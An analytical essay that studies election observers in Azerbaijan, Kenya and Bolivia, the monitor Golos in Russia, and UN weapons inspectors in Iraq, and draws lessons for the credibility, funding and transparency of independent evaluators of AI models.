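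These are correlations, and they do not explain every case. GUAM endorsed Azerbaijan's election although two of its members, Georgia and Ukraine, were in open conflict with Russia. The researchers also found no link between hosting low-quality observers and ties to China, which holds no national elections and has less reason to promote such observers.

If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, a government's choice of a lenient evaluator may reflect its alliances more than a wish to hide a bad model. Better evidence about the model would then do little to change that choice.

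### What split verdicts do

A friendly observer can help a government just by making people unsure whether an election was clean. After the OSCE and the Council of Europe criticised Kazakhstan's 2004 election, the electoral commission's website quoted the CIS's praise at length, but only the kinder passages from the two critical reports. No mass protests followed. In Peru in 2000, by contrast, all three observer missions condemned the election, and after widespread protests President Alberto Fujimori resigned and fled to Japan.

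*Election Monitoring*, by Daxecker and Schneider, uses these two cases to introduce a study of 1,638 election rounds between 1980 and 2004. International observers attended 388 of them, and in 62 of those the government hosted both lenient and critical groups. Inviting a lenient group is risky because voters may take it as a sign that the government expects bad news. Daxecker and Schneider therefore expected mixed groups where leaders had most to fear from a critical report. Governments were indeed more likely to host a mix if the previous election had been fraudulent or if they received a lot of foreign aid.

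Daxecker and Schneider's evidence that mixed observers protect a government from protest is weaker. Fraud led to significantly more protest when two or more high-quality groups were present, but not when the observers were mixed. However, the estimate for mixed groups was also positive, though very uncertain, and almost the same as the estimate for a single high-quality group. With so few cases, the lack of a significant effect is poor evidence of protection, and they acknowledge that the support is weaker than they had expected.

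Morrison and colleagues used a more direct measure, recording what the observers concluded as well as who came. They studied 328 observed elections between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies, and took the verdicts from news reports, where most citizens would have come across them. They counted a verdict as split if at least one mission approved of the election and at least one rejected it outright. They then counted protests, clashes and similar events from three to thirty days after the vote.

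For an average election with two missions, the model predicts about twelve such events if both missions reject the election and about two if they disagree. On these estimates, one mission's approval cancels roughly the whole effect of the other's criticism. The result held when the researchers compared elections only within the same country, and when they accounted for media censorship and the quality of the election.

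This evidence is limited. Verdicts were split in only 9% of elections with several missions, or fewer than thirty cases in the sample. Governments also choose their observers, and a government organised enough to recruit friendly missions may be good at preventing protest in other ways.

To avoid the second problem, the team ran a survey experiment in Turkey in December 2022, with 583 people recruited through Facebook. Participants read about an imaginary presidential election in which the winner led by one percentage point and the loser alleged fraud. Some read that the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had both rejected the election. Others read that one of the two, chosen at random, had rejected it and the other had approved it. People who read about a split verdict were more likely to call the election free and fair, and less likely to support protests. The split verdict had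 no clear effect on support for threats or vandalism.

Only 14% of the participants supported the governing party, whose leader had won about 53% of the vote in 2018. The experiment therefore mainly shows that split verdicts can discourage a government's opponents, who are most likely to protest. It measured what citizens thought, and no officials took part.

### Attacking the critical observer

Governments can also attack critical observers directly. In examples from Özkaraca and Pratt's 2026 draft, Russia called observers' findings on its 2007 election "biased, groundless and unbalanced", and Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro described the European Union's observers in 2021 as spies. After Azerbaijan's vote, a Russian analyst told local media that ODIHR's conclusions had "nothing to do with reality" and were an attempt to pressure the country's leaders, according to Azernews' *Russian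 analyst* (2020). In its official response, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the Early Elections* (2020), Azerbaijan's foreign ministry noted with satisfaction that every invited organisation had come, including the critical ones.

An attack on a critical evaluator and a friendly verdict from another can reinforce each other, because the friendly verdict does little for a bad model until somebody has cast doubt on the critic. Suppose again that a government thinks an AI model is 60% likely to be safe, and that one evaluator fails the model while another passes it. If the government fully trusts the first evaluator and thinks there is an even chance that the second passes everything, it should now think the model only about 13% likely to be safe. If it also thinks there is an even chance that the first evaluator fails every foreign model, the two verdicts nearly cancel out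 and its estimate ends at about 59%. These figures use the same illustrative clearance rates as before and assume that the two evaluators make their mistakes independently.

Özkaraca and Pratt tested the two tactics separately in an experiment. In one version, an imaginary Kenyan president attacked the observers, saying that they misunderstood the electoral process, relied on biased sources and should respect Kenya's sovereignty. In the other, the government cited an endorsement from the East African Community, which the researchers chose as an example of a low-quality observer.

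The Kenyan citizens' average opinion did not change, but strong supporters of the imaginary president found the rebuttals persuasive, while opponents trusted the election even less after hearing them. The attack also made Kenyans slightly more willing to protest (p = 0.047). They rated the attacked observer as slightly more credible, though that result was just short of statistical significance.

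The Kenyan and Turkish experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why the unchanged average seems to conflict with the Turkish result. In Kenya, the comparison group for the rebuttals read one critical report, and another group read a friendly one as well. In Turkey, the comparison group read two critical reports, so people given a split verdict read one fewer critical report as well as one more friendly one. Having one fewer critical report may account for much of the Turkish effect.

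Among the American officials, the critical report lowered confidence in the election by about 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The attack restored about 8 of those points, and the friendly endorsement had a similar effect. Neither estimate is conclusive (p = 0.06 and p = 0.09), partly because only 205 of the more than 12,000 officials the researchers contacted took part.

A government trying to protect its aid would do better to quote a friendly observer than to attack a critical one. The attack made officials less willing to continue aid to Kenya, even though it improved their opinion of the election. The endorsement had no such effect on aid, and it made officials more likely to mention uncertainty when they explained their decisions.

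An AI developer or its government could use the same tactic by responding to a failed evaluation with a passing result from another evaluator. Officials who lack the time or skill to compare the two evaluations might treat the matter as unsettled.

### Is the OSCE biased?

Criticism of an observer may also be justified. Russia and its allies have long accused the OSCE of bias, and in 2004 the presidents of nine post-Soviet states jointly accused it of "double standards". The suspicion has some basis, because countries in or close to the European Union and NATO supply most of the OSCE's election observers and much of the money and political support.

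*Bias in the eye of beholder?* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve, 2022) tested the accusation on 303 of the OSCE's final reports from 1995 to 2020. The researchers chose up to ten very favourable and ten very critical reports, then used an algorithm to score every report by how closely its vocabulary matched one group or the other. They compared these scores with ratings of the same elections by country experts working for V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy.

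The reports and the experts largely agreed. The expert ratings accounted for about 61% of the variation in the reports' scores, and the disagreements shrank over the years.

The researchers then looked at countries that had backed the Russian-led complaints. If those complaints were right, the OSCE's reports on these countries should have been harsher than the experts' ratings, but the researchers found no sign of this. After accounting for factors such as wealth, aid and mission size, they found that the OSCE was more lenient towards these countries, by about two-fifths of the typical gap between its reports and the experts' ratings. They call this a "pushback effect", in which years of pressure led the OSCE to soften its criticism.

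The evidence that the OSCE was not harsh is stronger than the evidence that it was lenient, because the difference between the two groups of countries was close to zero without those adjustments. The study also does not show why the OSCE was lenient. Mochtak and colleagues accept that observers may simply have missed newer ways of rigging elections.

A suspicious government could also reject the benchmark because the experts may have read the OSCE's reports before giving their ratings, or may share the OSCE's idea of a good election. Mochtak and colleagues reply that experts also criticised elections in Russia and Belarus that the OSCE had not observed. That makes copying less likely but does not rule out a shared outlook.

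Other evidence suggests that established observers do have biases, though not the one Russia alleges. The OSCE's reports were also more favourable to richer countries and those with more income from natural resources. Kavakli and Kuhn argue in *Dangerous Contenders* that observers are more likely to overlook fraud if its victims are people their sponsor considers dangerous, such as Islamist parties. This kind of bias helps governments that a sponsor wants to keep in power. For AI, it suggests checking evaluators for leniency towards their sponsor's friends as well as harshness towards its rivals.

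### A parallel practice with its own standard

Some researchers object to calling the CIS missions fakes. *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, published by E-International Relations, describes them as a parallel practice that copies the OSCE's methods and language but applies a different standard. Its author, an Austrian who has observed elections for the OSCE, compared 16 statements by the two organisations on elections in four countries and interviewed 13 practitioners, one of them from the CIS.

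The observers differ mainly in which law they put first. OSCE observers judge an election against international agreements and consider national law only where it does not conflict with them. CIS observers first check whether the authorities followed national law. According to Azernews' *CIS observer mission* (2020), their interim report on Azerbaijan listed the country's own laws, CIS documents, non-interference and respect for sovereignty as its guides.

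The CIS's approach appeals to people who resent Western governments telling others how to run elections. The CIS can also point to real weaknesses in the OSCE's work. For example, the author once observed voting in Kazakhstan with a partner when neither of them spoke Kazakh or Russian. Tunisians' trust in the Arab League's short, loosely organised missions suggests that doubts about Western observers can matter more to an audience than an observer's methods do.

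A second standard is also useful to governments. Several OSCE interviewees said that the CIS waits for the OSCE to announce its press conference and then schedules its own an hour earlier. One described a meeting between a head of state and four observer groups. Two groups praised the election, the CIS mentioned minor shortcomings, and the OSCE listed serious ones. The head of state then let the television cameras in and announced that all the groups but one were quite satisfied. The CIS interviewee thought the truth usually lies "somewhere in between".

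In Azerbaijan, the choice of standard explains only part of the disagreement. ODIHR's main criticism was that the laws themselves prevented competition, and an observer who checks only whether officials obeyed those laws would not find that. But the CIS verdict was wrong even by the CIS's own standard. Its observers told President Aliyev that no violations of the law had been recorded. On the same day, the joint mission reported significant violations in the counting, and Azerbaijan's own election commission later cancelled the results in four whole constituencies and at 167 other polling stations.

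If two AI evaluators disagree about what "safe" means, a government could likewise check whether each one caught the faults that its own definition rules out. It would not have to decide first whose definition is right.

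## Observers' verdicts rechecked in Kenya and Bolivia

After Azerbaijan's election, governments could cite whichever observers they preferred. Kenya and Bolivia each had an independent check of what reputable observers had said. Kenya's Supreme Court inspected the paperwork and computer systems behind a 2017 election that observers had cautiously praised. In Bolivia, three academics redid the statistics behind observers' warning about the 2019 election.

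### What observers said about Kenya

In Kenya's presidential election on 8 August 2017, President Uhuru Kenyatta's main opponent was Raila Odinga. Staff at each of 40,883 polling stations counted the votes and wrote the totals on a paper form. The law required them to send the form electronically to a constituency centre and the national centre. The election commission then had to check the forms and publish them online.

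Observers reported on 10 August, the day before the commission announced a winner. The Carter Center (2017) rated voting "very good" or "reasonable" at 406 of the 422 polling stations it assessed. It also warned that electronic transmission of the forms had proved unreliable, and that the commission was displaying national totals without the supporting forms. It thought the paper forms still allowed a proper check, and it gave no overall assessment because officials were still adding up the results.

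John Kerry, the former US secretary of state who co-led the mission, sounded more certain. GantNews reported that he was confident in the election's "integrity" and praised the commission's transparency. Reuters' *Kerry says Kenya election candidates with complaint 'must follow process'* (2017) reported that he also said Odinga's concerns deserved serious attention.

The African Union's observers visited 464 polling stations and watched the count at 37. In their *Preliminary Statement* (2017), they called a final verdict premature but said that everything they had been able to observe, including the transmission of results, met Kenyan and African standards. The Carter Center had called the transmission unreliable on the same day.

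### What the Supreme Court checked

According to *Kenya's annulled presidential election* (Mutuma, 2021), the commission declared Kenyatta the winner by 54% to 44%. Odinga challenged the result on 18 August. The court ordered an inspection of the forms and the commission's computer systems. The court's registrar and two independent IT experts supervised the inspection, with agents of both sides present.

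In *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya found that the commission had not received results from 11,883 polling stations when it declared the winner. Four days later it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 stations, covering up to 3.5 million votes, and Kenyatta had won by about 1.4 million. The chairman had relied only on the constituency totals, without checking them against the polling station forms.

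Some of the constituency forms also looked doubtful. Of the 291 forms, 56 had no watermark, 31 had no serial number and five lacked the responsible officer's signature. A director of the commission had sworn that all the forms had security features.

Odinga claimed that hackers had altered the results, and the commission's computer logs could have proved or disproved this. The court ordered the commission to open them, but the commission instead supplied logs on a hard disk and refused to say where they came from. The judges held this refusal against the commission and concluded that either someone had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify its own results. They did not decide which, and found no evidence of misconduct by Kenyatta.

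On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days, according to the case-law database judy.legal. The majority did not work out how many votes the problems had affected. It held that Kenyan law let it annul an election that broke the constitution's principles, however many votes were affected. One of those principles is that people can verify the result. Ndungu (2017) dissented in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, arguing that the problems were not deliberate and should not override the voters' choice. Kenyatta won the repeat election on 26 October, and the Supreme Court of Kenya dismissed two petitions against it in *Harun Mwau vs IEBC and 3 others* (2017).

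### How the observers answered

Lawyers defending the result had relied heavily on the observers' interim reports. The judges replied that hardly any observers had looked beyond the counting at polling stations, so the observers could not vouch for what happened afterwards. The judges did not dispute what the observers had seen at the polling stations, and they too had no evidence that officials had broken the law during the voting or the count.

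According to Mwakilishi's *The Carter Center Releases Statement Following the Nullification of the Kenyan Presidential*, the Carter Center responded that it had called the transmission unreliable in its first statement and that the mission's leaders had urged everyone to cross-check the results. On 17 August the Carter Center (2017) had also pressed the commission to finish posting the results. This is a fair defence of its written statements, but a weaker one of Kerry's remarks. Disillusioned Kenyans told Kerry on Twitter not to bother coming back for the next election, according to The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections?* (2018).

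An AI evaluator could have the same problem. It might test a model's answers and say clearly that it did not examine the company's security, and a minister could still cite the result as proof that the whole product is safe. Stating the limits in the text did not protect the Carter Center. Putting the limits in the headline might help, as might listing what the evaluator asked to see and did not get.

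Unlike observers, the court could also order the commission to hand over evidence and draw conclusions from a refusal. Most AI evaluators can't compel a developer to do anything, but a government reading their reports could still treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign.

### Do Western observers go easier on African elections?

The Kenyan ruling strengthened an old suspicion that Western observers tolerate worse elections in Africa than elsewhere. Dodsworth (2018), in *Double standards*, tested this using 633 national elections that Western observers attended between 1991 and 2012. She compared whether observers alleged significant fraud in elections of similar quality, as rated by experts for V-Dem, a project that measures democracy. She also controlled for other factors, including wealth, foreign aid, natural resources and earlier unrest.

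Western observers had an estimated 21% chance of alleging significant fraud in a poor election (rated 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 47% elsewhere. At the African rate, they would not allege significant fraud in about four in five of these elections, so the absence of an allegation is weak evidence that an election was clean.

The gap was clearest from 2002 onwards, and for questionable elections rather than blatantly rigged ones. Before 2002, the gap was within the margin of error at every level of election quality.

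Dodsworth found several things that influenced observers, but even together they did not fully explain the regional gap:

- Before 2002, part of the gap came from observers excusing flawed elections that improved on the previous one.
- From 2002, observers were about 13 percentage points less likely to allege fraud if complaints of fraud at the previous election had led to riots or protests.
- Observers who had alleged fraud at a country's previous election were more likely to do so again, which suggests that habit plays a part.
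- From 2002, observers were more likely to allege fraud in countries that received more aid. Critics had expected the opposite, because donors might want to protect their aid programmes.

Omulo has since looked to economic interests and China's rise to explain observers' verdicts on Kenya's 2017 election, in *Exploring the Link between Global Capital Expansion, Chinese Ascendancy, and the Verdicts*.

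The study's data cover only observers' headline verdicts and treat all Western observers as one group. Vote-buying may be more common in African elections, and observers may find it harder to condemn than stuffed ballot boxes. Observers' statements may also have influenced the V-Dem experts, though Dodsworth argues that this would tend to hide a double standard rather than create one. Kenya's 2017 election falls outside the study's period, and the court annulled it for a lack of transparency rather than proven fraud, so the study can't show that the observers there were lenient.

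Dodsworth compared whole regions of the world and found that Western observers were more likely to allege fraud in Asia and in post-communist countries than in elections of similar quality elsewhere. Mochtak and colleagues found that the OSCE was lenient towards countries that had backed Russia's complaints, but they compared countries within the OSCE's own area. This difference in scope may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

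### A late swing in Bolivia

Critics accused election observers in Kenya of reassuring people too soon, and accused the Organization of American States (OAS), a group of governments from across the Americas, of raising a false alarm in Bolivia.

On 20 October 2019, President Evo Morales was seeking a fourth term and had to beat the runner-up, Carlos Mesa, by ten percentage points to avoid a runoff. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) reports that Morales led by 7.87 points at 7:50 p.m., with about 83% of voting booths counted. The electoral authority then unexpectedly stopped publishing results for nearly 24 hours. When it resumed, he led by 10.15 points, and his final lead was 10.57.

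The OAS had sent observers, and the day after the vote it expressed "deep concern and surprise" at a "drastic and hard-to-explain" change in the trend. Protests broke out across the country. Mesa's party and other opponents of Morales cited the OAS when they called for a new election or his resignation.

On 10 November the OAS published the first findings of an audit, which listed the late trend among several concerns. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico. Security forces killed twenty of his supporters within a week. Bolivia held the new election in October 2020, and Morales's former economy minister, Luis Arce, won outright with 55.1% of the vote.

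Morales's agreement is a rare example of a government acting on an unwelcome foreign verdict. But protesters were putting heavy pressure on him, so his agreement doesn't show that he believed the OAS.

### How a lead can grow without fraud

In its final audit report, the OAS plotted Morales's share of the vote on each tally sheet, in the order officials had verified the sheets. It drew one smoothed line through the first 95% of the count and another through the last 5%. The second line started well above the end of the first. The OAS called this "a massive and unexplainable surge" and said Morales would not have won outright without it.

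The argument has two steps. An honest count should not produce a sudden jump, and this count contained one. Idrobo and colleagues dispute both.

Late votes can differ from early ones just because different people cast them. Suppose that 100 polling stations have 100 voters each, and that candidate A is more popular in the countryside, where stations report last:

| Stations | Candidate A | Candidate B | A's lead |
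|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in towns, reporting first | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 20 in the countryside, reporting last | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| All 100 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 10.4 points |

With 80% of the votes counted, candidate A leads by 8 points and seems to be heading for a runoff. The rural votes then raise A's lead above the ten points needed to avoid one, although nobody has changed any ballots.

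Bolivia's figures were similar. Morales needed to win the remaining 17% of the vote by roughly 24 points to increase his lead from 7.87 points to 10.57. Idrobo and colleagues found that his average lead in newly reporting booths had risen all evening, from near zero to about 40 points.

They think education explains much of this. Bolivia chooses each booth's vote counters by lot from the booth's own voters. Voters with less schooling were more likely to support Morales, and counters with less schooling probably took slightly longer. Small delays mattered because most booths reported within a few hours. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay was enough to move a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order.

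Idrobo and colleagues did not observe counting speeds, so this remains an inference. But the upward trend became much flatter once they accounted for education, region and how rural an area was. In their 2020 draft, also called *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, they reported nearly identical patterns in Bolivia's previous election, which nobody had disputed.

A sudden jump can also have an innocent cause. Each polling place sent photographs of its tally sheets to a central office, where staff picked at random from those that had arrived and retyped the figures before adding them to the count. Suppose that A's share rises steadily from 40% at the first station to report to 60% at the last. Staff keep up with the first 50 stations, so A's share has reached 50% when they stop for the night. The other 50 sheets arrive before morning. Staff then pick from these at random, so A's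 share on the next sheet is, on average, about 55%, and a graph of the count would show a sudden rise of five points.

Verification in Bolivia paused overnight, starting at 8:06:59 p.m., and Idrobo and colleagues found a jump at that moment. But the OAS had placed its jump three minutes earlier, at the 95% mark.

### Two mistakes in the OAS's graphs

Idrobo and colleagues found no evidence of a jump at the 95% mark. The OAS had drawn its lines by averaging nearby tally sheets, a method that is inaccurate at the edge of the data. If a candidate's share is rising, the average just before a dividing point comes out too low because it uses only earlier, lower figures, and the average just after it comes out too high because it uses only later, higher ones. This creates a gap between the two lines even when the data contain none. The gap disappeared when Idrobo and colleagues used the standard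 method of fitting short sloping lines instead.

A formal test estimated the jump at 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 7.3 (p = 0.63). This result doesn't rule out a modest jump, but it isn't good evidence for one. The OAS had also left out the 4.4% of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it said it had included them.

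The OAS made its other, simpler mistake when it repeated its analysis with the times from Bolivia's slower official count. It sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m., and saw a "striking upward trend" in the last 5%. Sorting the times chronologically removed the trend.

This was probably not the first such error. After Honduras's 2017 election, the OAS called for a new vote partly because the opposition's lead had seemed to collapse in the same way in every region. Idrobo and colleagues found that the regional graphs had identical shapes, apparently because the analyst had reprinted the national trend for each region.

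### The OAS's reply

The OAS replied that its audit of the Bolivian election rested not only on statistics but also on problems its auditors had found with computer servers and tally sheets. The reanalysis doesn't address that evidence. Idrobo and colleagues say they have shown only that the voting pattern can be explained without fraud, not that the election was free of it.

The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but the statistics served a different purpose from the other evidence. Problems with servers or tally sheets can show that somebody changed some votes or was able to, but the OAS used the late surge to argue that Morales would not have won outright without it. Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, used a separate statistical model to estimate fraud at individual ballot boxes and concluded that fraudulent votes had not decided the result (Mebane 2019).

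### What publishing the data and code achieved

Researchers had detailed results to work with soon after Bolivia's 2019 election. Mebane's paper appeared in November 2019. According to Rosnick (2022), Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover released a paper alleging fraud that same month. But the OAS had not yet published the code behind its graphs.

In a draft dated 7 June 2020, Idrobo and colleagues traced the apparent jump to an error by the OAS's analysts. The OAS responded by posting its data and code, and David Rosnick then found the sorting mistake. Outsiders could therefore find the first error from the results and published graphs, but they found the second only once they had the code. Morales had been out of office for almost seven months by the time of the draft.

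Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers post their data and code with their report. A disputed election attracts so many researchers that somebody would probably catch a serious error quickly. They also suggest that observers decide in advance when they will use statistics, and have someone review the analysis before publication.

Open code also makes the critics' own allegiances matter less. The SSRN page for *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2020) lists Rodríguez, one of the three academics, as affiliated with the Center for Economic and Policy Research, the Washington think tank that hosts Rosnick's critique. A supporter of the OAS might suspect Rodríguez and Rosnick of taking sides, but could put the times in the right order and see the same result. The journal that published the reanalysis also had its own analyst repeat the work successfully.

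The argument continued after publication. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defended the claimed jump by comparing average support for Morales before and after the 95% mark in six of Bolivia's nine regions. Such averages can't distinguish a jump from a steady rise. Escobari and Hoover later published a journal article that again found evidence of fraud, and placed their data in a public archive (*Replication Data for*). Rosnick argued that their methods detect fraud where none exists. *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, by Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, continued the dispute over the same votes in November 2024, five years after the election.

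None of these studies measured whether Bolivian voters or officials changed their minds. The early reactions suggest that methods mattered little to people who liked the verdict. Mesa's party, which stood to gain from a runoff, cited the OAS long before outsiders could check its code. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also endorsed the audit's findings in 2019. In Tunisia, too, the losing party's voters were the ones who responded to a critical report.

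A government with its own analysts can learn more from published code than most voters can, if it wants to know the answer. AI evaluators sometimes have good reason to keep test questions secret, as the US government does with some of the benchmarks it uses on Chinese models. They could still publish their scoring code on the day they announce a result, so that others could look for mistakes like the one in Bolivia that placed evening directly after morning.

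## Monitors accused of serving foreign sponsors in Russia and Iraq

Golos, a Russian election monitor, and the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq were accused of serving foreign governments, whereas critics of the observers in Kenya and Bolivia mostly attacked their work. The source of each monitor's money or staff later changed, so it is possible to see how much that helped. The evidence is what governments said and did, which is a more direct measure of official acceptance than a survey of voters, though it doesn't reveal what officials privately believed.

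### Golos and its foreign money

Golos, whose name means "voice" or "vote", began in 2000 as an association of Russian non-profits that monitored elections. By 2008 it worked in 40 regions. Some of its money came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy and the European Commission.

Golos coordinated about 2,000 monitors for the 2011 parliamentary election and ran an online map where anyone could report a violation and attach photographs or recordings. The map received more than 4,500 reports, including some that employers had threatened to cut workers' pay. An open map can also attract false reports, and prosecutors accused Golos of presenting rumours as fact. The television channel NTV accused Golos of disrupting the election for American money.

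Russia had no foreign-agent law until July 2012, when it passed one requiring non-profits to register as "foreign agents" if they took foreign money and engaged in political activity. Two months later it expelled USAID. In April 2013 Grigory Melkonyants, one of Golos's leaders, announced that Golos had suspended all foreign funding. The same month, the Justice Ministry brought its first case under the new law, against Golos. Its evidence was a Norwegian human-rights prize, although Golos and the donor both said Golos had not accepted the prize money.

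### Did giving up foreign money help?

For a few years, some officials treated Golos better. It reorganised as a movement without legal registration, and in September 2014 the Moscow City Court rejected the "foreign agent" label. A regional Golos group received money from the Russian presidential administration. In 2017 a member of the Central Election Commission attended a Golos forum for people from 35 regions, according to Global Voices' *Russia has lost its 'Voice'* (2025).

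Other parts of the state kept up the pressure. Police raided Golos's offices and employees' homes in July 2015, with an NTV crew alongside them. The official reasons for acting against Golos also kept changing:

| Year | Action | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Fine | Publishing election data in the five days before the vote |
| 2013 | Six-month suspension | Refusing to register as a foreign agent |
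| 2016 | Court order to dissolve the original association | Serious breaches of the law, after a complaint about missing documents |
| 2021 | Foreign-agent listing for the movement | Foreign-agent rules, which now also covered unregistered groups |
| 2025 | Five years in prison for Melkonyants | Organising the activities of an "undesirable" foreign body |

The "undesirable" body was the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO), which Russia had banned in 2021. Melkonyants pleaded not guilty, and his defence said that the Golos movement was not affiliated with ENEMO. The Moscow City Court upheld the sentence, according to Caucasian Knot's *The appellate court upheld the sentence of Grigory Melkonyants*.

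Golos closed on 8 July 2025. In a statement quoted in Meduza's *Independent Russian election-monitoring group Golos shuts down after co-chair is sentenced* (2025), it said that the ruling against its co-chair exposed every participant to prosecution, along with people who had only asked for legal advice. In 2026 the government declared the defunct movement "undesirable".

Giving up foreign money therefore brought at most a partial and temporary reprieve. It may still have helped Golos last longer, since nobody knows whether the authorities would have closed it in 2013 if it had kept the money. Golos also kept some foreign ties, including membership of ENEMO until 2021, so an official who sincerely feared foreign influence could have objected to that membership instead.

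The official reasons and the timing both count against that charitable reading. None of the reasons given after 2011 was that Golos had reported something false, and the authorities tended to act close to elections. They fined Golos two days before the 2011 vote and listed the movement a month before the 2021 one. The Moscow Times (2025) traces the Kremlin's anger to the violations that Golos documented in 2011, in the 2012 presidential election and in the 2020 vote that let Vladimir Putin stay in office until 2036.

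Other governments may repeat such an accusation. Cottiero (2024), in *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, argues that authoritarian governments back each other's claims about foreign agents because an ally's support makes the claims more believable. If four allied governments make the same complaint about an AI evaluator, an outside government should not count it as four pieces of evidence.

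### Foreign-funding laws elsewhere, and the American cuts

A government can reasonably ask who pays an organisation that judges its elections. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act applies mainly to lobbyists and consultants who act for a foreign government or other foreign client and under its control. The Russian law presumes control from any foreign support, however small, so an organisation can't clear itself by showing that its donors had no say in its findings.

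Other countries have set thresholds:

- **Ethiopia.** A 2009 law barred groups that got more than 10% of their money from abroad from working on human rights or democracy. Parliament replaced it in 2019.
- **Hungary.** A 2017 law made groups register and label themselves if they received more than about €20,000 a year from abroad. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020. Hungary repealed it in 2021, but two years later created an office to investigate foreign influence.
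- **Georgia.** A 2024 law made groups with more than 20% foreign funding register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power".

An evaluator that depends on one foreign government may also lose its funding. In January 2025 President Trump paused American foreign aid, and by March his administration had cancelled more than four-fifths of USAID's programmes. The National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute, two American non-profits that had trained and funded election observers in many countries, closed programmes and dismissed staff. That July the State Department told its diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear interest in doing so.

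In April 2025, after the cuts to American funding, Georgia made foreign grants to local groups subject to government approval. This suggests that American money was not the real objection, but it is only a rough test because European donors were still active there.

### What the inspectors in Iraq borrowed

In Iraq, the accusation turned out to be largely true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It kept severe economic sanctions in place to make Iraq comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

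UNSCOM depended on foreign governments more than its cash budget showed. It spent about $25–30 million a year, and this money came mostly from Iraq, at first from frozen assets and later from oil sales. But governments also lent it experts, aircraft and equipment, which the United Nations valued at about twice the cash.

The United States was especially close to UNSCOM's work. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA in the 1990s and later UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war (Iraq Inquiry, 2010) that UNSCOM's teams travelled through an American marine base in Bahrain, where they received briefings before inspections and debriefings afterwards.

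### Two eavesdropping operations

On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the forces that guarded Saddam Hussein. American officials soon confirmed that they had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the mission, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

That defence was partly true. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, which used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages that Iraqis used to hide weapons from inspectors. The units hiding the weapons also protected Saddam, so the messages helped Washington in other ways too.

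Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, also described a second operation that lacked that justification. From March 1996, UNSCOM sent pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

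The evidence for the second operation is weaker because it comes from classified documents and unnamed American officials. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas.

If the story is right, Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, defended UNSCOM sincerely but wrongly. According to associates, Butler said that in that case the two of them had "been played for suckers". American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting the inspectors and accepted it because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

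An AI evaluator that borrows engineers, software or computers from a government or a developer could be in the same position. Its denial of spying would do little to reassure a sceptical government, even if everyone believed the evaluator was honest, and that government would want to check the equipment.

### How UNSCOM lost the Security Council

Spying was only part of the reason. On 15 December 1998, about three weeks before the newspaper stories, Butler submitted a report saying that Iraq was not cooperating fully. UNSCOM left Iraq that month, just before the American and British air strikes that followed the report. According to the Acronym Institute, Russia's UN ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that Butler had lost Russia's confidence because of the report.

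China also complained about accountability. Its ambassador said UNSCOM had misled the Security Council, taken chemical agents into Baghdad without permission and decided on its own to withdraw, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999).

The espionage reports weakened UNSCOM's defenders. IPS reported at the time that the United States and Britain could no longer push for a return to the old arrangement. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekeus later told the inquiry that Britain had forced the Council to dissolve UNSCOM despite American doubts.

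### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. It also wanted inspections to become, "if anything, more intrusive", according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

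| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Largely on loan from governments | UN employees |
| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets, then Iraqi oil revenue, plus some government donations | Iraqi oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Several channels and several groups handling it | One specialist received it, and suppliers got nothing in return |
| Way into Iraq | American base in Bahrain | Cyprus |
| Oversight | The chairman reported to the Council | The Council also had to approve the organisation and its work programme |

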